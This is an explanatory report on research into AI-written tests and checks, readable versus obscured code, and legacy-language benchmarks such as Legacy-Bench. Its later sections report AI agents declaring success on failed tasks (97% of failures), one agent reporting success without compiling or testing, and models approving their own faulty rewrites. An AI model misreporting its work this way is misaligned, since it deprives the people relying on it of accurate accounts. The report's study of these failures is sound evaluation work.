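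Molinelli and colleagues tested models on writing only the check. They collected 13,866 checks that developers had added to 135 open-source Java projects after 1 September 2024, too late for the models to have trained on them. They removed each check from its test and asked a model to write it, given the rest of the test and the methods the test called. The best of the ten open models reproduced the developer's text, in whole or in part, about 29% of the time, and the weakest about 3%. These figures understate the quality of the models' checks, because two checks can be written differently and mean the same thing.

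The researchers therefore also compared mutation scores, the share of planted faults that the tests detect. They did this for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on four projects.

| Project | No checks | Model's checks | Developers' checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% | 80% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% | 52% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 45% | 50% |

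The averages of 43% and 45% are nearly equal, but the model did worse than the developers on three of the four projects. Without the fourth, nfe, the averages would be 31% and 40%. The comparison also uses only 79 model-written checks. The researchers removed the 32 that did not compile and the 8 that failed when run, leaving those tests without a check.

The researchers inspected the other 39 by hand and found them all correct, while all 8 failing checks were wrong. Someone who did not know the intended behaviour could not have judged the failing checks wrong, because a failure can also mean that the program is wrong. The experiment shows that a model can often write down what working code does, but not that it would notice faulty code.

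The model's checks were also sometimes weaker than the developers'. Where a developer had written out the exact text that a method should return, the model might check only a property of it, such as how many attributes an element had. This would be like testing only that the late fee is above zero.

Checks that do not compile are easier to prevent. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation*, Molinelli (2025) built a tool that restricts a model to words that are valid at each point in the program, and tested it on 3,448 recent checks. Of the checks generated with the tool, 80% compiled and 59% passed, compared with 10% and 7% for a larger model without it. About a quarter of the checks that compiled still failed, so a check can compile and still contain the wrong expected value.

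### Tests written from faulty code

Many test generators are unlikely to find bugs because they are designed to produce tests that pass. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) made this argument in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. A generator that discards every failing test also discards the tests that would have revealed a bug. Prompts add to the problem because they include the program more often than a description of what it should do. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods of generating checks with a model and found that 75% included the program in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation.

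In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how buggy code affects the tests written by 11 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and had the models write tests from both. They called a test misguided if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. An earlier study had counted every test that passed on buggy code as misguided, but most of those tests also pass on the fixed code, because most inputs do not trigger the bug.

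The buggy versions led to significantly more misguided tests and fewer tests that found the bug. In one example, a method was supposed to compare two pieces of text, which Java can store in several kinds of object. The buggy version treated "abc" in one kind of object as different from "abc" in another, and the model wrote a test that required this wrong answer.

Charoosaei and colleagues cite another study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%. They also summarize *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), which found that models tend to write tests that record what the code does rather than what it should do, although these tests detected more faults than those of EvoSuite, an older generator without a language model. However, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that models can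 sometimes infer what the code was meant to do and write a test that exposes the bug.

Mistakes of this kind also build up over time. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated projects that repeatedly accept a faulty change and its generated test. In SciPy, an average run introduced 23 faults, and the generated tests still enforced 20 of them at the end. Across the three libraries, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults, and a system without developer tests would not have even that protection.

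### Other evidence of what the code should do

Zhao and colleagues then tried to keep the fault out of the tests. They had the model briefly describe what the method was for, then write tests from that description alone. This produced fewer misguided tests and found more bugs, with about as many false alarms on correct code as before. Giving the model the description alongside the code did not help much.

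This can work when the purpose of the code is common knowledge. Most programmers, and most models, expect a method called "equals" to treat two copies of "abc" as equal. No such convention exists for accounts starting with 9, so a description written from the faulty late-fee routine would probably mention a 1.5% fee but no exemption.

Seeing the code around a fault can also help a model write the check. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took 36 real Java bugs and, for each, a test input known to trigger the bug. They gave a model the input and varying amounts of the buggy code, without mentioning a bug, and asked for the check. A check counted as a success if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Over 2,160 runs, the success rate was 41% with the input alone, 40% with the buggy method added, and 54% with the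 whole class containing that method. The best combination of model and instructions reached 74%.

These were old models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, so current ones may well do better. Bodicoat and colleagues describe one example in detail, and it shows where a model might find the right answer. It comes from jsoup, a library that processes web pages. Copying a list of permitted page elements should produce an independent copy, but in the buggy version a change to the original also changed the copy. The comment above the faulty code reads "Deep copy an existing Safelist to a new Safelist", and "deep copy" is the standard term for an independent copy, so a reader could check the code against the comment. In an old system the comment may be missing or as wrong as the code.

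Molinelli and colleagues found that adding the class made almost no difference, which seems to contradict this result, but the two experiments measured different things. Molinelli and colleagues mostly measured how closely a check resembled the developer's, and their requests always included the code of the methods that the test called. Bodicoat and colleagues measured whether the check could distinguish a buggy version from a fixed one, which is closer to what a team with suspect code needs.

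A written requirement is a better source than either. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote a plain-language requirement for each of ten fixed bugs in a Java library. Five models then wrote functions meant to return the right answers, without seeing the library's code or any examples. Each function serves as a pseudo-oracle, a second program whose output can be compared with the library's. The functions agreed with the researchers' reading of the requirements in between 66% (Mistral-7B) and 89% (DeepSeek-V3) of test cases.

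The results depended on the rule. All five models were perfect on a rule about time zones, but none could handle one that chooses a number format by counting decimal digits. Rules about digits matter in billing, where the late fee on 45.67 depends on the third decimal place. The study is a pilot with ten bugs from one library, and none of its models is current. Its requirements were unusually good because the researchers wrote them while looking at the fix. A team working from an outdated tariff sheet would probably get worse results.

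Models can write good tests once the right behaviour is established. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17% for human-written tests. The study tested regression testing at the time of a bug fix, when the corrected behaviour is available. The human tests were general-purpose, and bugs that such tests catch are less likely to survive long enough to enter a collection of real bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were also good at spotting unfair tests in the audit by Aggarwal and Hu, but they had a written task description to judge against.

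### Updating tests when the code changes

Tests that were correct when written can go out of date. Suppose the company starts rounding late fees instead of truncating them, and exempts accounts whose numbers start with 8. The test that expects 0.68 on a balance of 45.67 now fails. The test that expects 1.50 on 100.00 still passes, but it doesn't check the new rounding rule. No test covers the exemption. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, call these three cases breaking, stale and missing.

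Shang and colleagues' benchmark, TEBench, has 314 past changes to ten open-source Java projects. An agent receives the changed program with the old tests and has to find and update the tests that need changing. The answer key is the developers' own changes to the tests. Shang and colleagues ran seven combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, both models from early 2026.

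The search for affected tests was scored by F1, which is high only if an agent finds most of the right tests and changes few others. All seven combinations of model and agent software scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. The five models that ran in the same agent software differed by only 3.6 points, so choosing a better model made little difference. On average, the agents scored 60% for breaking tests, 53% for missing ones and 36% for stale ones.

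The order arises because agents run the tests, repair those that fail, and stop when everything passes, so they have no reason to look at a stale test that still passes. In a change to how jsoup indents its output, one old test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the text. The three agents that Shang and colleagues examined closely all repaired the three failing tests, but none updated this one. Where only stale tests needed work, the agents' updates scored 78%, so the main difficulty was finding the stale tests.

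A simple program without AI, which listed every test that used the changed code, found 66% of the affected tests. No agent found as many, but 98% of the program's list was irrelevant. The agents also changed too many tests when little was needed, about 3.6 on tasks where the developers had changed one.

The scores probably understate how well the agents did, since a sensible update counts as wrong if the developers made a different one. Producing tests that run was no longer a serious problem. The seven combinations scored 88% to 99% for tests that compiled and passed, whereas half of the checks in the experiment by Molinelli and colleagues failed. An agent that can run a compiler can correct such errors itself.

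### Disagreement among sampled programs

When nobody can say what the right output is, a team can still ask a model for several programs and check whether they agree. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure. A model's incoherence on a task is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Its error is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input.

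When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that they disagree, called incoherence, therefore cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities of being wrong, so incoherence ≤ 2 × error. If two sampled programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error is at least 10%. The inequality sets no maximum for the error, because programs that always agree may all be wrong.

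This can happen with the late fee. Suppose the sampled programs differ only in that some correctly truncate the fee and others round it, which changes half of all fees.

| Share of programs that wrongly round | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Disagreement among the programs is highest when they are evenly split between right and wrong answers. It is the same at error rates of 10% and 90%, and it is zero when every program makes the same mistake.

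Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. For each exercise they sampled ten programs and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval exercises where a model made errors, and on 69% of those in MBPP. When the programs agreed on every input, the average error was 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11% overall, and 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% overall. Some of the remaining error may come from vague exercises, where all ten programs follow a reasonable reading that differs from the official solution.

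The model's skill made little difference to detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, had detection rates of 69% on MBPP and 72% on HumanEval, while the small Ministral 8B had 70% and 74%. Generating more programs helped more than running them on more inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs detected 40% of the exercises with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased detection only from 68% to 74%. Increasing the randomness of the model's output also helped, because it made the programs more varied.

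The method can rank models without official solutions, and its ranking of the 16 models closely matched the usual ranking. It is less useful when the description leaves out a billing rule, because sampling more programs will not reveal the omission.

The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that each task has one correct behaviour. If the description doesn't say how to round, two programs can disagree even though both follow it. For a team with an old system, such a disagreement may be the most useful result, because it gives the team a precise question for the billing clerk, such as whether the fee on 45.67 should be 0.68 or 0.69.

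### A model reviewing its own rewrite

An even easier check is to ask the model whether its own code is right. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested this on code moved from Python 2 to Python 3. When Python 2 divides two whole numbers, it drops the fraction, so 5 / 2 gives 2, while Python 3 gives 2.5. Suppose an old program works in whole cents and calculates a late fee as balance × 15 / 1000. On a balance of 4,567 cents, it charges 68 cents in Python 2, but the same line returns 68.505 in Python 3. Nothing in the line shows that the program relied on Python 2 to drop the fraction.

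The researchers wrote 60 short pieces of Python 2 code. Twenty contained traps of this sort, twenty needed only a change of outdated notation, and twenty already worked in both versions. Eleven models rewrote every piece under three wordings of the request, for a total of 1,980 rewrites. The rewrite changed the program's results in 39.7% of attempts on the traps, 12.7% on the outdated notation and 7.0% on the code that needed no change. For traps that involved numbers, the rate was 57%. Across all the code, results changed most often when the request stressed that other programs depended on the code, in about 32% of rewrites, compared with 19% when it directly instructed the model to preserve behaviour.

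These rates use a strict comparison that treats the whole number 2 and the decimal 2.0 as different. If they count as equal, the rate on the traps falls to about 27%. The difference is harmless in some programs but breaks others, such as those that use the result as a position in a list.

Each model then received the old code and its own rewrite, without being told who had written the rewrite, and judged whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 rewrites of trap code that had changed the results, so the rate of accepting wrong programs in the earlier formula is 31.7%. Even if the models had approved every correct rewrite, only about 83% of the approved rewrites of trap code would have been correct.

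Models approved anywhere from none to all of their own errors. Approving none does not prove that a model reviews well, since a model that rejected every rewrite would get the same result. Reddy and colleagues report individual results under anonymous labels, so they give no separate figure for GPT-5.1, the newest model.

Some of the approvals described the problem correctly. One review stated that Python 2 drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers and that Python 3 does not, but then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the new code used the same division sign. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could easily be reassured by it.

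A different model might catch such an error, but Reddy and colleagues did not test that, and their results give some reason for doubt. The models tended to fail on the same pieces of code, and at least eight of the eleven failed a small group of number problems under every wording. The reviewing models could only read the code, not run it. Running both versions on a balance of 4,567 cents would have shown the difference between 68 and 68.505, if the team still had a machine that could run the old version.

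## Experiments on code that is hard to read

The models that reviewed their own Python rewrites could read the code but not run it. An agent working on an old system often can't run the code either, so it must rely on reading it. Several research groups have measured the effect of readability separately from testability by changing how code looks while keeping its behaviour fixed.

### What makes code hard to read

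This is the late-fee rule as a programmer might have written it in Fortran 77, a version of the Fortran language from the late 1970s:

```
      SUBROUTINE LCHG7
      COMMON /BLK3/ IBAL, KD1, IFE
      IFE = 0
      IF (KD1 .EQ. 9) GOTO 20
      IFE = IBAL * 15 / 1000
   20 RETURN
      END
```

The routine follows the same rule as before, with money in whole cents. Fortran 77 limits names to six characters, so the first digit of the account code is called "KD1". Unless the program declares otherwise, a name that begins with a letter from I to N holds a whole number. Fortran, like Python 2, drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so the truncation rule depends on the first letters of "IBAL" and "IFE". If a programmer renamed them "BAL" and "FEE" throughout the system, both would become decimal numbers, and the routine would charge fractions of a cent.

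The COMMON line names a block of global variables. Each routine lists its own names for the values in the block, and Fortran matches them by position. Another file may call the same three values "N1", "N2" and "N3", so a search for "IBAL" can miss lines that change the balance. GOTO 20 jumps to the line labelled 20. In a routine with dozens of jumps, the reader has to work out every path that leads to each line.

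COBOL has a similar problem between whole programs. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) describes how one program writes a record to a file and the next reads it using its own field names. A customer's tax number may be "CUST-TAX-NUM" in one program and "WS-FIELD-01" in the other, connected only by its position in the record. At Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, the corporate tax number had about 20 variations. Reading the code was not enough for the bank's own COBOL experts to find them, so they used tools that follow data while the programs run.

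Models also struggle to follow connections between files in ordinary code. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gave models a pool of files and asked which ones a test would call, and in what order. DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model, did best, and its answers were exactly right 18.6% of the time.

Rare languages are also difficult for models. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on 80 problems in five deliberately odd languages, which have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. Models mostly failed to write valid code in the rarest languages, and wrote valid code with faulty logic in the less rare ones. COBOL is far more common than these languages, but most of it is private, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says models have trained on almost none of it.

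### Experiments that change the names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python programs without changing what the programs did. They asked four models to summarize each program, and GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference descriptions. Given a Minesweeper program with its original names, GPT-4o recognized the game and explained how a player wins. With the names replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

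On ClassEval, a set of realistic Python classes, scores for summaries of a whole class fell by 11 points (DeepSeek V3) to 29 points (GPT-4o, from 87.3 to 58.7). On solutions to programming contests, no model lost more than 6 points. Contest programs have short, uninformative names anyway, and a model can often recognize a standard algorithm from its structure. A billing rule has no such standard form, so results on old business code are probably closer to those on ClassEval.

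The same study asked models to predict a program's exact output. Changing the names in the code lowered accuracy, although names should not matter for this task. Using strings of nearly identical characters as names lowered it by an average of 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on the contest programs. Names that suggested the wrong behaviour, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds, lowered it by 4 points on ClassEval and 3 on the contest programs.

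Part of the loss came from models recalling fewer memorized answers. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the correct output for the old input. On contest programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with nearly identical names and twice with misleading ones. The familiar names had apparently helped it recall answers it had already seen.

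A later experiment in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) suggests the opposite about misleading names. It tested models on 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had also worked on. The most accurate model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted 64% of outputs correctly with either the original or meaningless names, but only 52% with misleading ones. The students scored 40% with the original names, 39% with meaningless ones and 38% with misleading ones. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and 20 functions are too few to settle which kind of name does more harm.

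Neither experiment involved an agent that could search a whole project. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, using models from the GPT-5 generation and its rivals. They ran the agents on SWE-bench Verified while a translator changed every project-specific name that the agents saw. For example, "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite". The translator changed the names back in the agents' commands, so the real program and its tests stayed the same.

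| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, new names | Increase in text read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 108% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 218% |

The amount of text read is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Reordering functions within files or rewriting the code near the bug in another style had smaller effects, of 0.8 to 3.4 points.

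The models had probably seen these projects in training, so the losses also mix the effects of readability and memory. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 tasks from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, comparing the original code with a version that combined new names, reordered files and rewritten code. The model solved 17.3% of the tasks in each version but read 22% more text in the changed one. This suggests that unfamiliar names mainly make an agent's search longer. However, the model solved only about 19 tasks in each version, so the test could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points. The new names were also ordinary English words, which are easier to tell apart than "KD1" and "KD2".

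### Obfuscated and decompiled code

Some companies scramble their programs to stop others from copying them, a practice called obfuscation. In a common method called control-flow flattening, a tool cuts a function into pieces, puts them all inside one loop, and adds a variable that records which piece runs next. The result resembles old code full of GOTO jumps, because the order of the lines no longer shows the order in which they run.

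In the experiment by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, flattening lowered the small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 64% to 57% and the students' from 40% to 34%. Accuracy tended to be lower when the variable had more possible values, though the correlation was weak.

Models can also undo the scrambling, but the tidy code they produce may be wrong. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes a cleaned-up program that was short and compiled without errors. The original took the larger of two heights in a branching structure, but the new version added them. Someone who saw only the new version would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

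Decompiled code is even harder to read, because a compiler usually discards the comments and most of the names, and a decompiler reconstructs approximate source code from what is left. Companies that have lost the source of an old program have to work from decompiled code. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small compiled programs that human analysts had already studied. The models could inspect the code with a professional decompiler but could not run it. A grader then checked each report the models wrote for seven facts about the program.

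GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one fact of the best human analysts on both programs. The other six models were less consistent. When the researchers supplied clearer versions of the code, models with publicly available weights improved substantially, while the scores of the leading commercial models did not change significantly. The strongest models in the study could therefore analyze small programs without readable code.

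Size is harder to overcome. The successful agents mostly fetched large amounts of code and seldom looked at any of it twice, which works only while everything fits in the model's working memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a limit of a million tokens and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group of programs, were too large even in decompiled form. An old system made of thousands of linked programs would exceed the limit too.

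### Code health, success and cost

CodeHealth, a commercial score of how easy code is to maintain, runs from 1 to 10 and falls when code has long functions, deep nesting or duplicated logic. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score predicts how often AI models break code. Two of the four researchers work at CodeScene, which owns the score.

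The experiment used 5,000 Python solutions to contest problems, half of them "healthy", meaning they scored at least 9. Models refactored the solutions, which means improving their design without changing their behaviour, and the contest's tests showed whether each one still worked. The two Anthropic systems refactored a sample of 1,000.

| System | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
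|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The differences are statistically significant for the first five models but not for the two Anthropic systems. This is only weak evidence that code health doesn't affect stronger systems. Claude Code broke 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, about the same proportional gap as for the other models, but there were too few failures to rule out chance. It also made fewer risky changes, and often only renamed variables or adjusted the layout.

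CodeHealth was a poor guide to individual programs. A simple predictor based on CodeHealth, length and the AI model's uncertainty scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A team could use CodeHealth to choose which parts of a system to start with, but it can't replace checking the result.

For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of Java and Python projects. The two projects in each pair behaved the same but differed in cleanliness. In three pairs an agent made a clean project messier, and in the other three an agent cleaned a messy one. Both researchers work at SonarSource, and they used its analysis tool to define "clean". Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

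The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. On cleaner code it read 7% less text and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The change in the amount of text read ranged from 47% less to 44% more, depending on the task. The largest reduction came from a project in which a cleanup had split a huge function into small ones with descriptive names, so the agent could find the right one by searching. Elsewhere, splitting up the code gave the agent more places to read.

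Messy code therefore made the work more expensive but no less successful, at least for one agent on projects it could build and test. The projects were also modern, and half came from SonarSource itself. The experiment does not show what happens when code is both messy and untested.

### Explaining old COBOL programs

Many companies want a readable explanation of an old system before they change it. These explanations are hard to evaluate because the usual method compares them with ones written by people. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) notes that most old COBOL programs have no human-written explanation, and that a model can write a fluent summary that gets the business logic completely wrong.

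Nikita and Thiyagarajan M (2026), in *LegacyCodeBench*, check explanations of programs by running the programs. They collected 200 COBOL programs of 300 to 3,000 lines from public repositories and had five systems document each one. Their software extracts statements about behaviour from the documentation and tests them against the original program. These tests count for 50% of the score, the presence of all required sections for 30%, and the quality of the documentation for 20%.

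| System | Total | Sections present | Documentation quality | Behaviour confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| AWS Transform | 88% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
| IBM Granite 13B | 87% | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

The last column is nearly the same for all five, so the ranking comes mostly from documentation quality. The benchmark's makers, at Kalmantic Labs, conclude that specialized COBOL products significantly outperform general models, but Claude Sonnet 4 beat one of the two products they name and confirmed slightly more behaviour than the other. They also call understanding old code critical to a "$2 trillion legacy modernization industry", so they have an interest in showing that the tools work.

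A score of about 90% for behaviour is still good for models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the programs were public, so the models may have been trained on them, and none was longer than 3,000 lines. The method is also better at catching false statements than omissions. If the documentation gives the 1.5% fee correctly but omits the exemption for accounts starting with 9, the program doesn't contradict anything in it. Vague documentation loses points, but that helps only if the omission makes the text vague.

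### What the code does and why

Running a program can confirm that accounts starting with 9 pay no fee, but not that they are staff accounts. A model given only the code has to infer the reason.

In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in the code of 51 recent Java projects with meaningless ones and asked three models to restore them. The best setting recovered the exact original name 16.4% of the time. Many wrong answers were still reasonable, such as "getResource" for "getURL". Supplying more of the surrounding code did not always help.

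A reasonable substitute name is often enough for someone who needs to know what the code does. Names that also give a reason are dangerous because the next reader, human or machine, may take a guess as fact. A model could rename "KD1" to "firstDigit", which anyone can verify, or to "staffFlag", which is a guess about the company's history.

Agents act on written statements that are wrong. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents whose project instruction files contained outdated lines. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they almost always followed an outdated test command that tested nothing, and sometimes the result was reported as a success. They followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs but never relied on an outdated location for the code. In an old system, a wrong explanation of a rule may be harder to notice than a missing folder.

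Sometimes the code contains enough evidence to infer a purpose. Cognition describes a healthcare company whose claims program had special steps for restarting after an interruption. Devin concluded that they existed to prevent duplicate transactions. This is a common reason for such steps, and a test could support it by interrupting the program and counting the payments. An exemption for a particular digit has no common reason, so a model can only report it and leave the question of its purpose to a person.

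### Whether AI-written code is readable

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, *Needle in the Repo*, tests the structure of AI-written code with 21 small C++ tasks. Each task has hidden tests of the code's behaviour and a hidden check for one aspect of good structure, such as reusing existing code. The 23 combinations of model and working mode passed both on an average of 36.2% of the tasks. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each passed both on 12 of the 21.

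The pass rate was 53.5% on single-step tasks but 20.6% on tasks with several steps, where each change builds on the previous one. The most difficult tasks required the code to avoid unnecessary dependencies between its parts, and only 2 of 46 attempts at them succeeded.

Code that fails the structure check isn't always hard to read. In one task, 17 of the 23 combinations wrote a separate one-line "add" function for each type of number, while the check required a single general version. Four one-line functions are easy to read and are a nuisance only when somebody has to change all of them. The researchers also chose which patterns the checks look for, and the models could not run code as they worked, unlike in normal use.

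Models can improve readability when that is the task. In the study by Borg and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the CodeHealth of 69% of the unhealthy programs without breaking them. When agents add features, they seem to make code harder to read. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs, which ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable human-maintained code.

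In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own code.

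The cause was mostly incorrect code. Two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed tests from an earlier change. Where all the earlier tests passed and the next task was not already solved, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (2.7 points better, with an interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). Three changes may be too few for poor structure to build up, and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines. The readers were agents, so the study doesn't measure how hard the code would be for people to read. The agents never saw the tests that their earlier changes had failed, and a team without tests would not see those failures either.

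## Benchmarks on legacy languages and old repositories

The readability experiments mostly used modern programs that researchers had made harder to read. Several companies instead test agents directly on COBOL, Fortran and other old languages. Repair tasks need tests that somebody writes from a known solution. Migration tasks ask for the same program in another language, so testers can compare the new program's output with the old one's.

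Benchmarks for legacy languages are recent. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* introduced COBOLEval, a set of 146 short problems. Its makers knew of no earlier public measurement of how well language models write COBOL. Models at the time often wrote COBOL that did not compile, so it could not be tested. Current agents compile and run what they write, so their remaining errors are harder to see.

### Repairing and writing old code

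Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, released the broadest of these benchmarks in April 2026. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes hundreds of tasks, including payroll, insurance claims and telephone billing, in six old languages. In each task, the agent must fix a bug, write a new feature or move a program to another language. Each task comes with written instructions, source files, data and hidden tests, and the agent can compile and run its program.

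Twelve combinations of model and agent software solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks, although the same models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Droid running GPT-5.3-Codex solved the most. The table shows Factory's published scores by language.

| Language | Share of tasks | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 46% | GPT-5.3-Codex 34.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 18.1% |
| Java 7 | 32% | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 54.2%, GLM-5 40.6% |
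| BASIC | 6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.0% |
| C (1989 version) | 5% | Claude Opus 4.6 34.3% |
| Fortran | 5% | GLM-5 67%, on migration tasks only |
| Assembly | 5% | GLM-5 0%, on bug fixes only |

Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL. GPT-5.3-Codex led on COBOL but did poorly on C, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on C and had the worst COBOL score Factory singles out. The smaller languages each make up about 5% of a few hundred tasks, so a few tasks can decide which model leads. Cosine, another company that builds coding agents, ran three models on about 200 tasks in COBOL and three other specialist languages. Its *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages* calls the results early signals and warns against treating them as definitive rankings.

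Tchourakov and colleagues attribute the gap between Java and COBOL to the feedback each gives. When a Java program fails, it usually stops and prints the chain of calls that led to the failure. The agent reads this, changes the code and tries again. A COBOL program with a similar mistake often keeps running. COBOL programmers declare how many digits each numeric field holds before and after the decimal point. If a program copies a late fee of 1,500.00 into a field with room for only three digits before the point, the field holds 500.00, and no error message appears.

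In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of the correct $125, which made every total that depended on it wrong. The program compiled, ran, produced a normal-looking report and passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests. If the agent had been able to see the tests, the five failures would have revealed the mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because COBOL's errors are less obvious than Java's and models have also seen much less COBOL in training. Separating these effects would require letting agents see the tests on the COBOL tasks and measuring how far the gap closes. The write-up does not report such an experiment.

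### Agents that report success when they have failed

In 97% of failures on Legacy-Bench, the agent concluded that it had solved the task, so an agent's own report is almost useless as a check. Suppose the figure applies to the best combination, which solves 42.5% of tasks, and that the agent also reports success whenever it is right. In 100 tasks, it would then report success on about 98 and be right on 42 or 43 of them. A report of success would therefore raise the probability that the work is right only from 42.5% to about 43%.

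The failures follow five patterns, and a team would need different checks to catch them.

Small logic errors were the most common. One example is the incorrect health deduction, which only someone who knows the right deduction, or a program that calculates it, would catch.

Missing features were almost as common. The agents handled the usual inputs and left out the unusual ones. One program was supposed to convert seven special codes in web pages but converted only five. Leaving out the exemption for accounts starting with 9 would be the same kind of error. A test catches such an error only if the person who wrote the test thought of the missing case.

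In other tasks the calculation was right but the output had the wrong format. One program printed a register, a small storage slot in a processor, as "0" where the tests expected "Q0". People would understand either, but old systems often pass files to one another in fixed layouts, and the next program may reject or misread a file with the wrong format. Comparing the output with a single correct sample is enough to catch this.

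The fourth pattern is errors in individual bytes, such as a missing line break at the end of a file. These are easy to make because old business systems store numbers in unfamiliar ways. Packed decimal, for instance, puts two digits in each byte and the sign in the last half-byte. A fee of 0.68 in a seven-digit field takes four bytes in packed decimal but seven as ordinary characters. If the agent writes the wrong form, every field after it shifts by three bytes.

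The rarest pattern was a misreading of the instructions. The resulting program is consistent with itself, so rereading or rerunning it doesn't help.

Agent software makes some difference. Factory tested four models in both Droid and the model maker's own agent, and Droid scored higher each time, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. According to Tchourakov and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI reported success on three tasks without compiling and testing the code, while Droid makes the agent repeatedly compile, run and check its code. Factory has an interest in this comparison, and if the benchmark has about 300 tasks, a three-point gap is only about nine tasks. Forced checks help only with errors that show up when the program runs.

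### Which tasks are harder

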